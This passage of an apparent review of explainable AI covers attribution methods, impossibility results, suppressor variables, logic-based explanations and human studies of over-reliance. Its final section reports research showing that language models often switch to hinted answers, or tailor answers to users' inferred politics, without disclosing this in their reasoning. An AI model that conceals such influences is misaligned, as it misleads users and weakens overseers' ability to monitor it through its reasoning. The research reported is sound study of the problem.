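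Averaging over 25 models suits a bank that wants to know which features matter for predicting default in general. But a refused applicant needs an explanation of the particular model the lender used to refuse the loan, and the average may not describe that model unless the lender also averages the models' decisions. The reversals show that the lender's choice of random seed can change the reasons an applicant gets, but not that SHAP was wrong about any of the models.

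### What an attribution cannot reveal

People often use a feature's attribution to predict what would happen if that feature changed. In one study of clinical trials, researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's result for patient survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites this example and proves that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

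Their theorems apply to any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline $\mu$, the set of inputs with which the method compares $x$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

A feature-attribution method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each use a single feature, the method gives each feature the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

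The proof also needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. A single training example outside that range is enough to meet the baseline condition. Second, the class of models includes piecewise linear functions, which can behave one way near $x$ and another way further away. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

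A model with one feature shows why the problem arises. Let the applicant have $x = 1$ and the baseline be $x = 0$.

- **Model A** is $f(x) = 2x$. Its output rises steadily from 0 to 2.
- **Model B** rises with slope 4 until $x = 0.75$, where it reaches 3, and then falls with slope −4. At $x = 1$ its output is also 2.

Completeness forces the attribution to be 2 − 0 = 2 in both cases. An applicant who sees a positive attribution may conclude that raising $x$ will help, which is true for model A and false for model B. When a model with more features is a sum of functions of one feature each, linearity makes each feature's attribution depend only on its own function, so one can construct the same misleading example for any feature.

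Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a limit on any rule for deciding, from the attribution alone, between two kinds of behaviour, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls. Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of being right across all the rising models, and sensitivity is its lowest chance across all the falling ones. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "falling" with probability $p$ has a specificity of $1 - p$ and a sensitivity of $p$. These add up to 1, and no rule that uses the attribution can guarantee more:

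$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

The same limit applies to deciding whether a model responds to a feature at all. For example, a model may respond to a watermark on an X-ray even if the watermark's attribution is zero.

Models trained on real data may rarely resemble model B, and the worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often they do. But Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that errors occur with significant probability for simple polynomial models, and they report failures in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. Practitioners can do better than guessing if they know more about the model. For example, if a lender has required that the score never fall as income rises, model B is impossible. But then the applicant can learn which direction to go from the requirement itself, and the attribution adds nothing on that point.

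Attributions are still reliable for linear models. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a very small change, but SHAP and integrated gradients can get even this wrong because they also depend on how the model behaves at the distant baseline. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and running the model many times. Two runs are enough to distinguish the models above, since at $x = 1.1$ model A's output rises to 2.2 and model B's falls to 1.6. Questions that cover a wide range or many features at once need more runs. SHAP and integrated gradients still correctly divide the difference between the model's output and its baseline output among the features.

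*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result, even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features. In the lender's model from the first section, no two single-feature scores can correctly predict the effects of removing the low income, the past default or both. Scores of 2 for income, 1 for the default and 2 for the combination predict all three effects, because those are the points the model adds. But 20 features have 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups, so someone has to decide which groups to include.

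### Credit for features unrelated to the outcome

A model can rely heavily on a feature that has no connection with what it predicts. Suppose the label $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal chance, and $n$ is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, independent of $z$. The model sees two features:

$$x_1 = z + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The best model is $f = x_1 - x_2$, which always equals $z$. Feature $x_2$ is pure noise, but subtracting it removes the noise from $x_1$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

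In a case with $z = 1$ and $n = 3$, $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 3$. With an average case as the baseline, the usual version of SHAP gives $x_1$ an attribution of 4 and $x_2$ an attribution of −3. If $n$ is −3 instead, the label and output are the same, but the attributions become −2 and 3, so the noise appears to be the whole reason for the positive prediction. Another version of SHAP, which takes the correlation between features into account, gives less extreme attributions of about 0.71 and 0.29 in the first case, but it still gives $x_2$ credit.

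Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use an example with the same structure and list the methods that assign importance to suppressors, including gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations. They think suppressors are common. For instance, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model will use age to adjust the blood pressure reading, and an explanation may then present age as a reason for the diagnosis. Lighting and weather can play the same role in photographs.

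Tests that remove features don't reveal the problem. Replacing $x_2$ with its average raises the model's mean squared error from 0 to 9. Retraining a linear model without $x_2$ gives an error of 0.9 at best, barely better than the error of 1 from always guessing zero. By both tests, $x_2$ is essential. Haufe and colleagues conclude that faithfulness measures share the limitations of the methods they assess. They propose a different requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method should give a feature importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the label.

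Whether SHAP has made an error here depends on the question.

| Question about $x_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the output change if someone edits $x_2$ and leaves $x_1$ alone? | Yes |
| Does the output change if the noise $n$ itself changes? | No, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ change together |
| Does $x_2$ help predict $z$ on its own? | No |
| Does $x_2$ help predict $z$ once $x_1$ is known? | Yes, it removes all remaining error |

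The first question is about the model as a function, and the attribution is a correct answer to it. A method that assigned zero attribution to $x_2$ would mislead a developer who wants to delete unused inputs. The second and third questions are about the world that produced the data, and nobody can answer them from the model alone. The same weights of 1 and −1 would mean something different if the two features were independent and each carried its own information about the label.

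So this seems more like a correct answer to a different question than an error in the calculation. It can still do harm, because people usually want to know about the world. A radiologist who sees a heat map on tissue unrelated to cancer may reject a sound model. An auditor who finds a large attribution for sex in a hiring model may conclude that the model discriminates, when it may be using sex to remove differences between men and women from another feature. A doctor who acts on a counterfactual may treat something that changes the model's prediction without changing the patient's risk.

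A method that meets Haufe and colleagues' requirement for single features can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose half of all patients carry each of two gene variants, independently of the other, and a disease occurs when a patient has exactly one of them. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, but together they determine it completely. The method would give both variants a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues mention unknown combinations of genes as something people hope to discover with explanations, so the requirement would need to cover groups of features to serve that purpose.

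Haufe and colleagues recommend a family of methods, called Pattern, that relates the model's output to each feature separately. In the example above, the covariance with the output is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so Pattern credits only $x_1$. Newer versions extend this to some nonlinear models. These methods need data as well as the model, and they meet the requirement only under stated conditions. Haufe and colleagues also point out that a linear model or an additive model like Caruana's has the same problem, since a reader can see the weight of −1 on $x_2$ without knowing what it is for. More broadly, they propose that researchers write down exactly what a user needs to know before designing a method, which is close to what Shanklin and colleagues ask of faithfulness measures.

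### Logic-based explanations and their cost

Another response is to replace scores with statements that a computer can prove about the model. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, complains that popular explanations can be logically unsound, and gives the example of one that fits both a refused loan and an approved one. An abductive explanation rules this out. It is a set of features $S$ whose values guarantee the prediction $c$, whatever values the other features take:

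$$\forall x' :\; \Bigl(\bigwedge_{i \in S} x'_i = x_i\Bigr) \rightarrow f(x') = c$$

The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the prediction if their values were free to vary.

In the lender's model, neither low income nor a past default guarantees a refusal on its own, so the only abductive explanation is the two together. Each is a contrastive explanation by itself, matching the applicant's two counterfactuals. If a lender instead refused anyone with either of two faults, then for an applicant with both, each fault would be an abductive explanation, and the only contrastive explanation would contain both. These explanations therefore handle the case where ranking credit factors by the effect of correcting each one failed. However, a large model may have many such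 explanations, and the lender would still have to choose which to send.

Logic-based explanations avoid some of the faults described above. They are true of the model by construction, and they answer an exact question about how the output can change. But they don't solve the suppressor problem, because they prove facts only about the model, not about the world. To guarantee a positive output from $x_1 - x_2$ when $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 3$, one has to fix both features, so the explanation includes the suppressor $x_2$.

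One way to compute an abductive explanation is to start with all the features fixed and try to release them one at a time. At each step, a program called a solver looks for an input that matches the features still fixed but gets a different prediction. If none exists, the released feature was unnecessary. With 30 features this takes 30 searches, but each search covers up to a billion inputs even if every feature is yes or no. For many kinds of model the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

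Marques-Silva argues that this is less of a problem than it sounds. Modern solvers routinely handle logical formulas with millions of variables, and for random forests (large collections of decision trees) they have found explanations faster than heuristic methods. For single decision trees and some other simple models, finding one explanation is provably easy. Such an explanation is useful even for a tree, because the path through the tree can include conditions that the prediction didn't need. But for a large neural network such as ResNet, a formula that represented every operation it performs on one picture would be far larger than those that solvers routinely handle. The method also requires full access to the model, so outsiders can't use it to explain COMPAS.

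An explanation may be too long to be useful even when a solver finds it quickly. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) point out that the guarantee covers every combination of values, including ones that never occur. For a model that predicts income from census data, one explanation names a person's education, occupation, marital status and relationship. It includes marital status only because the solver has to consider unmarried husbands. Yu and colleagues extract rules from the training data, such as "if husband, then married", and let the solver ignore inputs that break them, which removes marital status from the explanation. The rules also make contrastive explanations more realistic, and they can raise the measured correctness of LIME and SHAP because impossible inputs no longer count against these methods.

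The shorter explanation is only as reliable as the rules behind it, because a pattern with no exceptions in the training data may still have exceptions elsewhere. Yu and colleagues therefore report which rules each explanation relies on, so a person can reject any rule that looks accidental. Other researchers shorten explanations by requiring only that the prediction hold with high probability, which weakens the guarantee.

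## Whether explanations help people decide and find errors

A statement about a model can be useless to its reader even if a computer has proved it. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have run experiments with thousands of online workers, hundreds of clinicians and, occasionally, other professionals such as factory inspectors. The results seem to conflict, partly because the experiments measure different things.

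### Four outcomes

A study may measure how well people predict a model's output, how accurate their decisions are when they use the model, how often they notice its errors, or how much they trust it. An explanation can improve one of these and leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

Trust is the least informative of the four, because people should distrust a bad model. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. That correlation doesn't tell us whether the models deserved the trust. The danger is over-reliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's incorrect output or inappropriately delegating a decision to it.

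Accuracy can also rise while people get worse at noticing errors. Take a yes-or-no decision where the model is right with probability $a$. People follow its advice with probability $r$ when it is right and $w$ when it is wrong. Their accuracy is then

$$a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and an explanation makes people follow its advice 10 percentage points more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. Their accuracy goes up by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, even though they catch fewer of the model's mistakes. To show that an explanation helps people tell good advice from bad, a study has to report separately how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Many medical studies don't record whether clinicians agreed with the AI. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review,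 found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, their decisions to accept or reject advice, and their attitudes together.

### A clear model whose mistakes people corrected less

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. The team varied only whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants could see its weights. Because the model was interpretable, an unfaithful explanation could not have caused the results.

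In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who had the eight-feature black box (0.25 points on a five-point scale). But they followed it no more closely, even though on ordinary apartments people would have done better on average by copying the model than by adjusting its predictions.

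The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. More surprisingly, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result. The evidence was weaker for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, perhaps because it was less unusual.

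Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two causes, anchoring and information overload. People had to guess the model's output before giving their own estimate, and those who could see the weights guessed accurately, so they may have anchored on a number that was too high. A display full of coefficients may also have distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, and the difference came back, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole cause. The difference essentially vanished again when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This fits the overload account and suggests an easy remedy, which is to have software flag unusual cases automatically.

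The participants were lay people using one kind of model for one task. The researchers had designed the unusual apartments by reading the model's weights, which showed that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. So seeing the weights helped experts look for errors in advance, but it seems to have hindered people pricing apartments one at a time.

### Whether a person and a model together beat both

If a model is much more accurate than its users, an explanation can improve their decisions just by persuading them to copy the model. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) therefore used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. About 100 online workers in each condition judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law-school entrance test. They earned bonuses for high accuracy,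 and on the review tasks, copying the AI was not accurate enough to earn one.

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score were right 89% of the time. Adding highlighted words that explained the answer gave 88%, which was not a significant change. In the other two tasks, people with the AI also did better than either alone, and showing explanations along with the confidence score again made no significant difference. Replacing LIME's highlights with phrases picked by one of the researchers didn't help either, so the poor quality of automatic explanations was probably not the main problem.

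The averages hid two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The team tried to prevent the loss in accuracy by also showing reasons for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. They still had to spot the cases where the AI was confident and wrong.

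People working with AI rarely do better than both people alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences between groups in standard deviations, using Hedges' $g$. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$).

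Much depended on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$), and when the AI was better, it fell short of the AI ($g = -0.54$). One set of experiments shows this with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

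Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Explanations made no significant difference in their analysis, and they recommend that researchers give explanations less attention. That conclusion is hard to draw from this comparison, though, because experiments with explanations may have differed from those without them in many other ways.

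Experiments that directly compare explained and unexplained advice are better evidence. As part of a meta-analysis of 27 articles, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled such comparisons with 7,706 participants. People performed only slightly better with explanations than with the AI's advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger effects, so the true gain may be even smaller. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference. An earlier meta-analysis of nine papers, summarised in *Explain To Decide* (2023), found no significant gain over the AI's output alone.

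The newest synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), is more favourable to explanations. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the 2024 analysis. As in 2024, people with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone ($g = -0.35$). This time, gains over people alone were larger in experiments with explanations than in those without ($p = 0.002$). The analysis was exploratory and again compared different experiments. A gain over unaided people could also come from following a strong AI more often, so this result is compatible with Haag's small effect.

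### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model's errors. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease was to be a cause. Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a deliberately biased model's predictions. About half also saw explanations in the form of heat maps of the chest X-rays.

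| Advice | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have revealed the bias, but clinicians still made errors by following the model. To recognise the bias from a heat map, they had to realise that the highlighted area showed bone, that low density was a sign of age, and that age was a poor reason for this diagnosis.

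The heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have done slight harm or recovered more than half of the loss, so the experiment doesn't show that they had no effect. But even a recovery at the top of that range would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

Heat maps have also added little to accurate advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. The experiment was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

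Results vary across medicine. In the published version of the scoping review, explanations often increased clinicians' trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but occasionally made clinicians more willing to accept wrong advice. They often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A developer checking a model before release has more time than a doctor with a patient, but may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help in this situation, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that a model could learn to recognise the class from this shortcut.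 They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images from other classes changed the model's prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

When the researchers knew about the tag, heat maps usually highlighted it in images that contained it, but could not do so in images without it. Heat maps also often highlighted the tag for normal models, which did not rely on it, so a user could wrongly conclude that they did. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to people who knew about it.

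The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team warned only one of the two groups about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median answers.

| What people saw | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
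|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores, from a method called TCAV, measure how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, such as "stripes". Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the shortcut model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't already suspect the shortcut.

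The median ratings are slightly more favorable to the explanations. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores gave the shortcut model a median of 3 and the normal model a 4, so the explanations may have raised some doubt, though not enough to stop anyone from using the shortcut model. But the medians are noisy, since people given a warning and no explanation rated the shortcut model above the normal one.

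*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in reply, based on a computational test without users, that some explanations may contain enough information to reveal an unknown shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues' measurements partly support this. On images without the tag, three of the four heat-map methods produced maps for the shortcut model that were only weakly similar to the normal model's. But a developer with a single model has no shortcut-free copy to compare it with.

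The pneumonia rules revealed an error that no one had suspected because they named asthma. A heat map shows only a location, so the viewer has to work out which property of that location the model used.

### Why explanations often add little

One cause is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the answer is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a threshold. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, a large language model that was right about 70% of the time on these tasks. Some also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy, but people followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

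The formula above shows why these two results can both be true. If explanations raise agreement with the AI by 5 percentage points, whether its prediction is right or wrong, and the AI is right 70% of the time, accuracy rises by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. An experiment of this size could easily fail to detect a 2-point increase.

Checking also takes time, and most checks find no errors. Workers in Bansal and colleagues' experiment spent about 17 seconds on each review. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and a careful check takes another 17 seconds and reveals half of its errors. Someone would have to spend over 11 minutes checking 40 answers, on average, to catch one mistake. It may be reasonable to skip the explanation and accept the answer, unless a mistake would be serious. An explanation makes checking more worthwhile only if it makes checks faster or more likely to reveal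 an error.

Many explanations don't help people decide or find errors, because they describe what influenced the model and not whether its answer is correct. If highlighted words suggest that a review is positive, the reader still has to read the rest to see whether the reviewer changed their mind, and so ends up doing the whole task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' review data and found that the explanations told people little about the right answer that they didn't already know. But in another experiment, on detecting deceptive text, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack.

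*Show me the evidence* distinguishes two kinds of remedy that designers have tried for over-reliance. Some make users weigh the evidence themselves. Others, such as explanations and confidence scores, help users judge the system's reliability. Asking people for their own estimate first, as in the third apartment experiment, is of the first kind. It takes extra time on every case, including the many where the model is right.

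### When explanations have helped experts

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest positive result, from a Siemens electronics factory. The 48 workers available on one shift inspected 200 product images in an exact copy of their normal task. They were randomly assigned to see either an AI quality score alone or the same score with a heat map of suspected defects.

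Workers with only the score had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, and those with heat maps reached 96.3%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on defective and faultless products.) The AI alone scored 95.6%, and nearly three quarters of the workers with heat maps beat it. Workers with heat maps took no longer over each image. They followed 98.6% of the correct predictions, compared with 93.5% for those with only the score, and overruled 96.9% of the wrong ones, compared with 86.4%.

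Here the heat map made checking easy. Every worker also had a picture of a faultless product, so they could compare the highlighted spot with the same spot in the picture and see whether a component was missing. Knowing where to look was enough to settle the question, so the heat map didn't need to describe the AI's reasoning in detail.

The same team ran a second experiment with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. The gain came from radiologists following the AI's correct predictions more often (82.1% of the time instead of 72.4%), as they overruled slightly fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% instead of 57.7%). By the formula above, this change improves plain accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 42% of the time. Radiologists detected 90.4% of lesions with or without heat maps, so the benefit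 was fewer false alarms. The heat maps may have been less useful for checking the AI because radiologists have no picture of the same patient's lungs without a lesion.

Written explanations have helped radiologists too, though it is less clear why. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were more accurate than those without AI by 12.2 percentage points and than those who saw the short answer by 7.2 points.

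Spitzer and colleagues think GPT-4's step-by-step argument helped radiologists judge whether its diagnosis was right. But GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its steps, with 80% of diagnoses correct compared with 75% for short answers. When the team kept only cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, the argument had no significant effect. They point out that this removes cases where the support made the most difference. Even so, radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with the argument (30.4%) as with the short answer (25.0% to 30.6%), so the argument doesn't seem to have helped them catch mistakes.

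The list of five diagnoses did much worse. Radiologists who saw it accepted the AI's first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where that choice was wrong, even though the list resembles how doctors normally reason and its alternatives might be expected to make them more careful. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

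## Explanations of large language models

In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the same model produced both the diagnoses and the explanations. A large language model generates text one word or word fragment at a time, and developers can have it write out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before it answers. Everything the model writes becomes input for the words that follow, so this reasoning can help produce the answer and is not simply a post-hoc explanation. But the network also does a lot of computation that never appears in the text, and this may determine the answer regardless of the stated reasons.

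Many researchers rely on a model's written reasoning anyway. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument would fail if the written reasoning did not reflect the model's computation. The share was 40% among the 35 papers on medicine.

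### The hint experiment

As with feature attributions, researchers have no correct account to compare the written reasoning with, so they plant a cause and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models with publicly available weights in this way:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
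3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, this kind of bias lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern but gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

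Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write much longer chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in only about 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In 2026, Young found mostly higher rates, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with an overall rate of 69.7% across 10,276 switched answers. Model size explained only about 7% of the variation.

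The results depended heavily on the kind of hint and the method of judging the reasoning. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and compared it with a second procedure, which accepted any reasoning that matched certain keywords and sent the rest to three other language models.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|
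| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question give this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, whereas the keyword rules only checked for a mention of it. This difference probably explains most of the gap for the professor hint, because a model can write that a professor favours C and then argue for C as if that opinion had not influenced its answer.

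How often a model's reasoning acknowledges hints can vary widely between studies, so a single rate is limited evidence about the model. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged hints in 39% of cases in Chen and colleagues' study, 59% in another study that Barez and colleagues cite, and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement could explain the difference from Chen and colleagues' result.

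Users who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hints, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks this suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A keyword count can't establish that, since a short answer naturally leaves out much of the reasoning. But whatever the reason for the omission, users who rely on an answer that doesn't mention the hint won't learn that it influenced the model.

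A hint that names an answer is also unusually easy for a model to mention. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used cues closer to what a model might find in someone's files. One question was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue revealed the user's political leanings. Some cues stated the user's preference in a summary, while others left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails or browsing history. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool.

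Gema and colleagues checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the cue. For all 15 open-weight models, the reasoning recorded this decision less often when the preference was implicit and when it came through a tool. The gap between user messages and tool output ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. In a separate task, each of the 11 models tested could read the cues well enough to identify the preferred side more than 80% of the time.

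Gema and colleagues estimate how often a model follows a preference without recording the decision to do so. They multiply the share of answers that follow the preference by the share of those answers whose reasoning doesn't record the decision. Answers followed the preference about half the time. If a model recorded the decision in 40% of those cases, 30% of its answers (0.5 × 0.6) would follow the preference with no record of the decision. An instruction to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between messages and tools for seven models, but for Qwen 3.5 it did so mainly by increasing unrecorded use of cues in user messages.

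### What the hint experiment leaves open

A low rate of mentioning the planted hint shows that the reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer. A high rate is harder to interpret because the test covers only that hint. As Barez and colleagues point out, reasoning that mentions the hint may still omit other important causes and include steps that had no effect.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) give the best defence of written reasoning in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that any explanation has to compress a vast computation into a short text, so one that leaves out the hint may be partial without being false. In their experiment with three small models, at least 80% of the cases failed the hint test. They then put the failed cases through two other tests. One replaced the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. The other made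 the model unlearn individual reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed when it answered without written reasoning. For some models, more than half of the failed cases passed one of these tests.

Like sufficiency and comprehensiveness, these tests check different claims. Removing or unlearning the reasoning shows whether its content affects the answer, while the hint experiment shows whether the reasoning mentions a particular cause. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can influence the answer through reasoning that never mentions it. For example, a hint in favour of C might lead the model to write mostly about the evidence for C. That evidence would then contribute to the answer, but the reader would not learn why the model had selected it.

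It can be a serious problem when a language model's explanation omits something that influenced its answer. Suppose a model agrees with a referring doctor's diagnosis because the referral letter suggested it, but its explanation lists only the patient's symptoms. The symptoms may also have influenced the answer, but a specialist would mistake the output for an independent second opinion.

Zaman and Srivastava tested whether omissions were just a matter of limited space by sampling the reasoning many times. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. This sounds reassuring, but 16 independent attempts with a 13% chance each would give almost the same result:

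$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

Someone who reads one explanation could still miss the hint 87% of the time. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata tags or marked with black squares, so limited space doesn't seem to explain those omissions.

Getting a model to mention hints more often may not solve the problem either. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested steering vectors, patterns of numbers that researchers add to a network's internal activity to change its behaviour. It warns that a vector may only draw attention to the planted cue, without making the reasoning a better account of other influences. With steering, the rate of hidden cue use still ranged from about 0.19 to 0.77, depending on the model and cue. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cautions that training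 a model to do well on one faithfulness measure may not improve its results on others.

### Which steps matter

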